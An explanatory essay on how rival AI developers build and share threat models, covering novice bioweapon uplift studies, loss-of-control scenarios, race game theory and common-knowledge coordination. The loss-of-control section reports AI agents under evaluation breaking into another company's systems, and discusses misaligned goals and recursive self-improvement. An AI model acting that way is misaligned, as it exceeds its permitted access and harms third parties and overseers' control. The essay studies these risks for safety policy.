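# Shared threat models and coordination between rival AI developers

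## What a threat model is and why rivals write them down

A threat model is a written account of how a harm could happen. It identifies an actor, the steps that actor would have to take, the abilities those steps require, and the damage that would follow. The practice comes from cybersecurity and national security. Since late 2023, frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) have applied it to their own products.

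OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for the same customers and researchers, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba compete with all three. The US and Chinese governments each want their own country to lead. A developer that holds back a model to make it safer may lose ground to one that does not. This is why it matters whether a shared account of the danger would help rivals hold back together or only make their disagreements more precise.

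The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how members build threat models. Analysts may start from a disaster and work back to the part an AI model could play in it, or start from something a model can do and work forward to the harm. The forum recommends doing both. It reserves threat modeling for a narrow class of risks: the model must add something that existing tools do not, the harm must be very large, there must be a credible, though not necessarily probable, path to it, and the damage must arrive too fast or last too long to put right afterwards.

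### A worked example: the novice and the biological weapon

The best-developed case is an untrained person using an AI model to make a biological weapon. Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines this actor as someone with less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home. It divides the path to harm into six stages: having the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building the weapon, releasing it, and amplifying the attack's effects. For each stage, it lists the kinds of help a language model might give.

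Much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but the novice lacks the practical skill that makes an experiment work. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, and people normally acquire it only in the lab. The account therefore depends on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that an AI model gives a person compared with the tools already available. If the model offers nothing beyond what a search engine would find, the account fails at this stage, however alarming its last stage is.

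Developers have no agreed figure for the damage. The Frontier Model Forum refers to severe harm to many people or economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cites the British government's risk register, in which a catastrophic event is one that causes more than 1,000 deaths.

Different parties could stop the novice at different points, several of which are listed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or leave data about pathogens out of the training material. Firms that synthesise DNA can screen their orders. Health authorities can watch for unusual outbreaks and prepare broad antiviral drugs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concludes that each link in this type of chain needs its own evidence,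 and that blocking one essential link lowers the risk along that route but leaves other routes open.

The evidence on uplift, the critical link, is mixed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early trials. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. A red-team exercise at the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in how workable attack plans were with and without AI help. Later models helped much more on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI help were about four times as accurate on such problems as novices without it.

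Laboratory results were different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site gave novices a sequence of real bench tasks. Of the 77 participants with AI models, 4 completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The trial found no clear benefit from AI, but too few people succeeded in either group to estimate the size of the effect with much precision. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI help more than doubling the novices' chances.

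Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, then reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a poor safeguard. Others still regard equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious barriers. The 2025 laboratory result came from older models, so it seems to be weak evidence about those on sale now.

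This disagreement shows why people write the steps down. The early trials scored written plans, the computer-based study scored answers to problems, and Active Site scored laboratory work. Someone who wants to show that AI is dangerous, or that it is harmless, can cite whichever study supports that view. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, recommends that researchers specify the chain of steps for any uplift study. Two competing companies that do this can at least tell whether they have tested the same step.

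### When the system is the actor

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The system takes the place of the novice, and no person has to want the harm. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: the system has abilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. There is less evidence than for biological weapons, which have a history. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the field. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now occurred together in a real incident. AI agents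 under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel did not predict severe loss of control. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts disagree about which steps would lead to loss of control, whereas the argument about the novice is mostly over how hard one known step is.

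Some threat models include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The Frontier Model Forum places it in the same category as systems that pursue unintended goals. The main worry is that if AI automates all of AI research, developers and governments may have far less time to deal with every other danger.

### Documents that rivals can hold in common

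Accounts of AI danger appear in four kinds of document. Public risk statements are usually short and open to signature. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions one, an open letter that called for control over the pace of AI development. Company frameworks are longer and bind at most the company that publishes them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Scientific assessments gather evidence across companies and countries, as the *International AI Safety Report* does with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Governments also issue joint statements, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both joined and which named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as risks of frontier AI.

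The documents with the most political authority tend to include the fewest steps of a threat model. A declaration can carry a head of government's name without specifying who would do what to whom. A company framework may be much more detailed, but competitors have no obligation to accept any of it.

A shared threat model is one that two or more rivals accept as a basis for decisions, and know each other to accept. Publishing a threat model is not enough to make it shared. The knowledge matters as much as the acceptance, because two companies might privately fear the same thing while each assumes the other is unconcerned, and both would then race. A document that removes this doubt can work as a coordination device, which is anything public that lets parties expect the same behaviour of one another. A rule or a number can also serve this purpose. For example, drivers can follow a rule about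 which side of the road to use without agreeing on the reasons for it.

### Agreeing on the danger, the mechanism and the remedy

People who say that rivals "agree about AI risk" may mean that the rivals agree that a danger exists, agree on how it would come about, or agree on how to respond. People often present evidence of one kind of agreement as evidence of another.

The easiest agreement to find is that a danger exists. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The paper examines precisely how such an attack would happen. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by Chinese and Western experts, includes loss of control among catastrophic and existential risks,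 but describes the conditions that could trigger such risks as insufficiently understood.

The Frontier Model Forum found its members converging on which domains belong in their frameworks: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. They still differed on how harm would arise, how likely it is and what would reduce it.

Agreeing on a remedy is even harder, and some of the most widely supported documents avoid the subject. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for experts from rival countries to work on one text, but a government can also endorse the science without changing anything.

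Rivals don't have to reach these in order, because parties can want the same safeguard for different reasons. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the UN panel's reading of the OpenAI incident. They argue that the agents did what their designers had set them up to do, that the failure was one of corporate oversight, and that the proper answer is legal liability. Yet the panel, too, called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. Both sides could support stricter security at AI companies without agreeing on whether the model or the management was at fault.

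### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that shared threat models help rivals act together. If two developers fear the same outcome and expect it to come about in the same way, they can compare their tests, set limits at the same step, and interpret a competitor's delay as caution rather than weakness. They can also pool their observations. This matters because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes in its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei alongside European researchers, gives consensus, mutual trust and collaboration as its aims.

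If this is right, developers should change their behaviour after a threat model is published, including those that did not help write it. Competitors' limits should become more similar. New evidence about a particular step, such as a better laboratory trial, should move several developers in the same direction. Coordination should also be closer on biological weapons, where the steps are fairly clear, than on loss of control. Most importantly, some developer should give something up, by postponing a release, restricting a profitable product, or handing evidence to a rival.

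There are already some weak signs of this. The Shanghai report takes its six stages from the Frontier Model Forum and from an earlier work by Bengio and colleagues, so a Chinese laboratory and its American competitors describe the danger in much the same terms. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests had raised, or could not rule out, the possibility of dangerous help with such weapons. But borrowing a vocabulary takes little effort, and each of the three companies acted under its own policy. None of this shows that any of them would have acted differently if its rivals had held a different view.

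The other hypothesis is that shared accounts entrench disagreement. People can agree to a vague warning more easily than to a detailed chain of events, because they may reject any one of its steps. An account that puts the AI system at the centre also makes technical fixes look natural, so those who blame corporate incentives will see the document as biased. Tucker and colleagues make this complaint. And an account becomes hard to change once a company or ministry has built policies and reputations around it.

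If this hypothesis is right, each camp will see the same incident as confirming what it already believed. Rivals will cite the same document to support opposite policies. They will respond to new evidence by arguing about the chain and will seldom revise it, and dissatisfied parties will leave to write their own accounts. Positions should be further apart, or at least harder to change, after publication than before. The dispute over the OpenAI incident fits this pattern, but Tucker and colleagues are outside critics, not competing developers, and there is no sign that the panel's brief hardened their view.

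Rivals' use of the same words is weak evidence for either hypothesis. They would also use the same words if the documents had no effect, or if the rivals who wrote them were already inclined to cooperate. The order of events therefore matters, and so does cost. If a company accepts an account and then gives up revenue because of it, expecting its competitors to do the same, that is much better evidence than another signature. Both hypotheses may also be true, but of different dangers. An account of novices using AI to build weapons could bring rivals together, while an account of loss of control drives the same rivals apart.

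## How a shared belief about danger changes the incentives in a race

Both hypotheses assume that what rivals believe about a danger affects whether they race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is true. Suppose two AI labs are each deciding whether to hold back a powerful new model for more safety work or race ahead with it, and at first neither sees any danger. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If one races alone, it wins customers from the other and gets 10, while the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 4.

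Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, since racing gets it 10 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival races. So both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do little to solve it, because a lab that fully believes its rival's promise to hold back still gains by racing.

The last row of the table adds the risk of a disaster in which each lab would lose 20, whoever caused it. Both labs put the probability of this disaster at 0.25 if one of them races, 0.30 if both do, and zero if neither does. Each lab's expected loss is therefore 5 when one lab races and 6 when both do. Subtracting these losses gives the values in that row.

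| What both labs believe | Both hold back | One races alone (racer, other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 6 each | 10 and 2 | 4 each |
| Disaster probability 0.10 if one races, 0.15 if both | 6 each | 8 and 0 | 1 each |
| Disaster probability 0.25 if one races, 0.30 if both | 6 each | 5 and −3 | −2 each |

In the last row, a lab does best by holding back if its rival holds back (6 against 5), but by racing if its rival races (−2 against −3). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It is stable for both labs to hold back or for both to race, because in either case neither lab can gain by switching on its own.

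A lab's best choice now depends on the probability, q, that it assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back gives an average payoff of 6q − 3(1 − q), or 9q − 3, while racing gives 5q − 2(1 − q), or 7q − 2. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing only if q is one half or more. A lab that fully accepts the danger but gives its rival a 40% chance of holding back should race.

In the middle row, the labs agree that racing is dangerous, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing yields 8 rather than 6 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Before the risk of disaster is counted, a lab gains 4 by racing alone, so the game changes only when the probability that a lone racer causes a disaster exceeds 0.20. A document that raised both labs' estimates of that probability from 0 to 0.10 would have no effect on their behaviour, while one that raised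 them from 0.15 to 0.25 could have a large effect. If the labs also came to put the probability at 0.40 when both race, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Suppose only one lab accepts the higher figures. The sceptical lab races whatever the other does. If the worried lab knows this, it expects −2 from racing and −3 from holding back, so it races too. An outsider could not tell from their conduct alone which lab was worried. For both to hold back, each lab must accept the account and know that the other accepts it, which is why common knowledge matters.

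Two labs that agree on how dangerous a race is may also still race if they disagree about what causes the danger. Both may put the chance of disaster in an all-out race at 0.30, but each may attribute most of it to the other's carelessness. If each believes that its own racing would add only 0.05, racing alone seems to be worth 9, and both race. A threat model that sets out the steps leading to disaster could correct this, provided that each lab recognises itself as the actor.

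### Dilemma or assurance game

Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the real race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human mental work, is a prisoner's dilemma, as the usual argument for racing assumes. One of its reasons is that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, since a state that does not survive gains nothing from winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

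*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that a catastrophe that would hit everyone cancels out when a competitor compares its options, leaving only the fear that someone else will get there first. This is nearly right where trust is already absent and a lab is sure its rival will race. In the example, such a lab faces a probability of catastrophe of at least 0.25 whatever it does, and holding back lowers that probability by only 0.05. But the cancellation fails if the rival might hold back, because then the lab's own decision to race creates the danger.

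The companies' public statements do not settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development, and that they thought no lab could slow down alone. Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but it fits an assurance game equally well, since holding back alone is a bad choice in both. The difference is that a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would still race if it were certain that its rivals would not. Support for a common limit is also a poor test, because a lab in either game would prefer a limit that bound everyone.

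### Experiments with known and unknown danger points

Economists have tested with real money whether a shared danger makes groups cooperate, mostly with climate change in mind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an early experiment that Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008. Six players each received €40 and chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had not paid in. Otherwise, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the experiment.

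An equal share of the target was €20 per player. At 90% risk, this was worth paying if the others paid too, because a player who gave nothing would keep only €4 on average if the group missed the target. Yet most groups missed it, and even at 90% risk only about half reached it. The players all knew how large the danger was and where it began. This seems to be the assurance problem, in which a contribution is wasted if the others fall short.

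In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten and varied what they knew. Each student could buy ten poker chips for a common pool at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip in the pool earned each member €0.05. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, all knowing that neither was binding.

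Of the ten groups that knew these figures, eight avoided the loss. In each of the two failures, one member contributed far less than pledged. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all of them avoided it. Then the experimenters made the threshold uncertain, with any number from 100 to 200 equally likely. The average pool fell from 151 chips to 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, seven groups were certain to suffer the loss and the other three had at least an 80% chance of it.

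On average, the students proposed higher targets when the threshold was uncertain, about 166 chips compared with 152. But 82% of the students facing an uncertain threshold then gave less than they had pledged, while 98% of those who knew the figures gave at least what they had pledged.

If the group is on track for exactly 150 chips and the threshold is 150, a student who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but causes a €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, withholding that chip raises the probability of the loss by only about 1 in 100, which adds an expected loss of €0.15. The student also loses the €0.05 the chip would have earned, but still comes out €0.80 ahead. Every student can reason this way, which explains the collapse. In general, the last chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost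 of a chip, which is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five widths of uncertainty. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the others had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. Groups also failed between 135 and 165. The share of students who gave at least what they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 80%, 55%, 46% and 18% as the range widened. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, apparently because they come from the same groups, so only the three widths between them add new evidence.

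Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, which sets out the theory behind these experiments, argues that when a threshold is well understood, "nature herself enforces an agreement". *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, but that the extra cooperation was usually too small to prevent the loss.

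### Racing with full knowledge of the risk

Unlike the experiments, which treat the danger as a line that a group crosses together, formal models of technology races treat it as a consequence of hurrying. In most of these models, the competitors already agree about the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

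The danger of the race also depends on enmity and on how widely the teams differ in capability. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Lower enmity makes the race safer. A wide spread of capability does too, because cutting corners then rarely changes who wins. Having fewer teams also makes the race safer in most cases.

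Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Take two teams with enmity of 1, whose capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the advantage from dropping all precautions. According to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, one third if each knows only its own, and five twelfths if each knows both. When each team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks if it believes itself weak, but weak teams rarely win. When capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities both reduce their precautions.

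*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model, so the state with the higher score does not always win. It calls a race decisive if a small lead almost guarantees victory. In this version, public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public information is safer because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

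They find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles but did not prove their claims. The United States, believing itself behind, built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible information might have prevented that race. The public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, because it showed the United States that it had a close rival, and the country then put speed first. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since they were chosen to fit.

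This matters for shared threat models because information about a danger differs from information about who is ahead. An agreed account of how a novice might make a weapon need not reveal any company's position in the race, though the test results that companies exchange to support it might. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become safer, or at least no more dangerous, as states on average consider a disaster worse. They also find that a state that cares about disaster lowers its own safety when its rival cares less. As in the two-lab example, one-sided concern therefore does less to make a race safe than shared concern.

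In both of these models the competitors choose once and cannot react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety knowledge. At low levels of danger, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels the firms may end up either racing or pacing themselves, and at high levels only pacing is stable. The two-lab example goes through the same stages as its probabilities rise. Faster safety research widens the range of danger levels at which pacing can last.

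Openness about progress helps sustain pacing in this model. If a firm can hide its internal progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and a long enough delay makes pacing collapse at intermediate levels of danger. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, whose model has firms choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Here firms can respond to each other, and each can use the same knowledge to make its restraint depend on the other's.

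### How far the results carry over to AI

No one knows at what level of capability an AI model would become catastrophically dangerous, or whether there is a single such level. In this respect AI resembles the experiments in which coordination failed. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this difficulty by assuming that both firms can observe the exact level of safety. Rivals could agree on a line of their own, such as a test score, but going slightly beyond it would not automatically cause a catastrophe. They would need some other penalty to deter companies from crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

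Groups can still cooperate under uncertainty, and they can tolerate a wider range of uncertainty when they have more to lose. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and in theory even the groups facing a threshold between 100 and 200 could have cooperated. People who think AI could kill everyone are describing a very large loss. But cooperation depends on how the loss each developer expects compares with what it gives up through restraint. In AI both may be enormous, because a developer, unlike the students, may have a company to lose.

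A larger prize can undo the effect of a shared belief about danger. If the payoff for racing alone in the two-lab example rises from 10 to 12, the lone racer gets 7 after the expected loss of 5. That is more than the 6 it gets if neither lab races, so the prisoner's dilemma returns even though neither lab has changed its mind about the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this with three labs that would all lose everything in a catastrophe. When the labs race, moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6%.

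Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.0025, while a racing lab needs a reduction of 0.083. Most of the gap, 0.075, comes from the hope of winning the prize, and another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard it creates. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at an assumed speed, and took the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The model therefore can't prove that real labs would race at such odds, but it does show that a shared belief in a very high risk is compatible with racing if the prize is large and goes mainly to whoever is early.

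The small number of frontier developers probably helps. In Gan's main set of results, two racing labs face a 53% chance of catastrophe, three face 75%, and four or five face 81%. A small group can also monitor its members more easily. But one defector can do more damage in a small group. In each of the two failed groups that knew their threshold, a single student caused the failure.

The two-lab example also leaves out inequality between developers. Suppose that holding back freezes the current ranking, so that the leader gets 8 and the laggard 4 instead of 6 each. With disaster probabilities of 0.25 and 0.30, the laggard still gets 5 by racing alone, which is now better than 4, so it races. The leader expects this and races too. Even if they agreed completely about the danger, the laggard would need a side deal, perhaps shared technology or revenue, before it would hold back. In *Resource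 heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players in the Milinski game started with unequal sums, from €20 to €60, and the burden was also shared unfairly.

A competitor that is behind may still act cautiously. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up. In an experiment, however, people chose an unsafe option more often when they were behind. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did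 not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option, but they chose it more often after their opponent had done so.

The findings about opponents and position came from exploratory analysis, after the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test a shared danger. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a more frightening estimate of the danger would slow a developer that sees its rival pulling ahead.

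## Why it matters that an account is public

Two labs that privately fear the same danger may still race each other. In the two-lab example, a lab should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Lab A sees Lab B releasing models as fast as ever and concludes that Lab B is unconcerned. Lab B concludes the same from Lab A's releases, and as both continue, each lab becomes more convinced of its mistaken view of the other.

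A private conversation gives rival labs only some of the assurance they need to show restraint. If someone at Lab A tells Lab B in confidence that A is worried, A still hasn't learned B's view and has no reason to expect restraint from B. If B replies that it is worried too, A knows B's view, but B can't be sure that A received or believed the reply. B may then suspect that A still expects B to race and will therefore race itself, in which case B should race too.

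The labs lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nobody has to think through the endless list. According to the philosopher David Lewis in *Convention* (1969), it is enough that something happens in the open, because this gives each person reason to believe the fact and reason to believe that the others have the same reason. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann gave the idea a mathematical form. For two people, A and B, we start with every situation that A cannot rule out, add every situation that B could not rule out if one of those were real, then do the same for A, and continue until nothing new appears. The fact is common knowledge if it holds in all of these situations.

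*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes neighbours who each watch an act of vandalism in their courtyard through a crack in the drapes. They all know about it, but none knows that the others do. Labs that find the same danger in private tests are in much the same position.

Even labs with common knowledge of the danger have to settle on the same place to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot talk to each other can still coordinate by doing what the others will find predictable. *Communication and action predictability* gives the example of two people who have agreed on a time to meet in a city but not on a place, and who both go to a famous landmark, such as Karl's Church in Vienna. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. Each person chooses it because they expect the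 other to think of it, even if it isn't the best place to meet. A published number can work in the same way. A developer looking for a common definition of catastrophe could use the British risk register's figure of 1,000 deaths because it knows that its competitors have seen it too, even though the figure has no special merit over 800 or 1,200.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that even a long exchange of private messages can fall well short of a public announcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version of his game in which one of two situations arises, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and only one player learns which.

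Suppose racing is safe in the first situation and dangerous in the second, and only Lab A finds out which situation they are in. If racing is dangerous, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each lab sees only how many messages its own computer sent.

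If A's computer sends nothing, there is no danger, and A races. If B receives nothing, either there is no danger (probability 0.51) or A's first message was lost (probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). B is therefore 99% sure that there is no danger, and it races too.

Next, suppose that A has found the danger and sent its message, but has had no reply. Either the message was lost (probability 0.01), or it arrived and B's reply was lost (probability 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099). Given that A has had no reply, the first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case B races. The chance that B holds back is therefore no more than 49.75%, which is less than the one half A needs, so A races even though it knows about the danger.

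B faces the same calculation if it has received and confirmed the first message but heard nothing more. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than A's next message, and A races without that confirmation, so B races too. The same argument applies at every later step. When the danger is real, there is a 90% chance that at least ten messages arrive. After ten messages, both labs know of the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on for several levels, but they still race.

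This result depends on how much confidence a lab needs. If both labs put the probability of disaster when both race at 0.32, instead of the original example's 0.30, each would need only 37.5% confidence to hold back. A's 49.75% would then be enough, and the labs could coordinate after one message. A more frightening account of the danger can therefore make up for an unreliable channel. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion also holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never all together, so a round of meetings between pairs of developers may achieve less than one meeting that all of them attend.

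The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed, also in 1989, that something weaker than common knowledge is often enough for coordination. They replaced knowledge with "common p-belief", in which everyone believes a fact with a probability of at least p, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on. When p is close to 1, people can coordinate approximately as they would with common knowledge, according to the summary in *Beyond unison*, an article on making music together.

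The e-mails fail this test because a lab that hears nothing back is only about 50% confident that its last message arrived. Suppose instead that Lab A publishes its warning, and that each lab independently has a 99% chance of reading and absorbing any given publication. A lab that has read it is 99% sure that the other has too, and knows that if the other has read it, the other is equally sure. Confidence stays at 99% through every further level of beliefs about the other lab's beliefs. Publication fails as often as a single e-mail, but it does not leave the last sender in doubt.

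### How people use public knowledge

Few people reason through endless levels of belief, so whether publicity changes what they do is an empirical question. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested this in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), with four experiments and, according to Pacific Standard, 1,033 participants. Participants played a butcher or a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to cooperate for a higher one, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. A player who tried to cooperate earned the higher profit only if the partner did too.

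The experimenters varied what the players knew about that day's payoff. With private knowledge, a player learned that cooperation would pay but not whether the partner knew. With one kind of shared knowledge, the player also knew that the partner knew. With another, the player also knew that the partner was aware of this. With common knowledge, everyone heard the payoff over a loudspeaker.

In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas says that about 15% of players chose to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives similar figures of about 10%, just under half and 90%. In every case the players knew that cooperation would pay if their partner joined in, so the large difference came from what they could assume about the partner.

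Public announcements do not always work best. In *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013), pairs of players faced the same coordination problem for thirteen rounds, and some received advice to choose the option that would pay both of them most. The advice helped even when neither player knew that the other had also received it. In some conditions, pairs in which each player knew that the other had received it coordinated more often than pairs with common knowledge. Players who meet repeatedly can also learn from each other's choices. Frontier developers watch one another over many releases, so they may need less publicity than strangers who play once, although a single failure to coordinate could harm them far more.

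De Freitas and colleagues studied the beliefs behind such choices. Participants read stories about two people who learned of the same event, and rated how sure they were of what each believed about the other's beliefs. When the two had witnessed the event together, the average rating fell only from 76% for beliefs with two levels to 72.5% for those with six. In an indirect test, 63% of participants thought that such witnesses had reason to hold beliefs of any depth, but 23% mistakenly thought the same when only one of the two knew that the other knew. A researcher who hears privately that a rival company's staff are worried may make the same error, assuming that everyone in the industry knows it and seeing no need for anybody to put it in writing.

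### When the public account is wrong

A published threat model may contain errors. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) examines the effects of imperfect public information, mainly with central banks in mind. In its model, many people each choose a number, and each wants it to be close to the truth and to what the others choose. The strength of the wish to match the others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public signal about the truth, and each person also has a private signal. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, and is written a for the public signal and b for the private ones.

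People who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of a/(a + b). In Morris and Shin's equilibrium, the weight is a/(a + b(1 − r)), which is larger whenever people also want to match each other. If the two signals are equally precise and r is 0.5, the public signal gets a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

Suppose several labs are each choosing the test score at which they will stop training a model. A joint report puts the danger point at 130, while one lab's own tests put it at 100. If the two figures are equally precise, that lab's best estimate is 115. It expects the other labs' tests to centre on 115 as well, so if those labs averaged their own results with the report's figure, they would stop at about 122.5 on average. The lab wants to match them, so it raises its limit above 115. The others reason the same way and raise theirs, which gives every lab a reason to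 go a little further, until this lab settles on 120.

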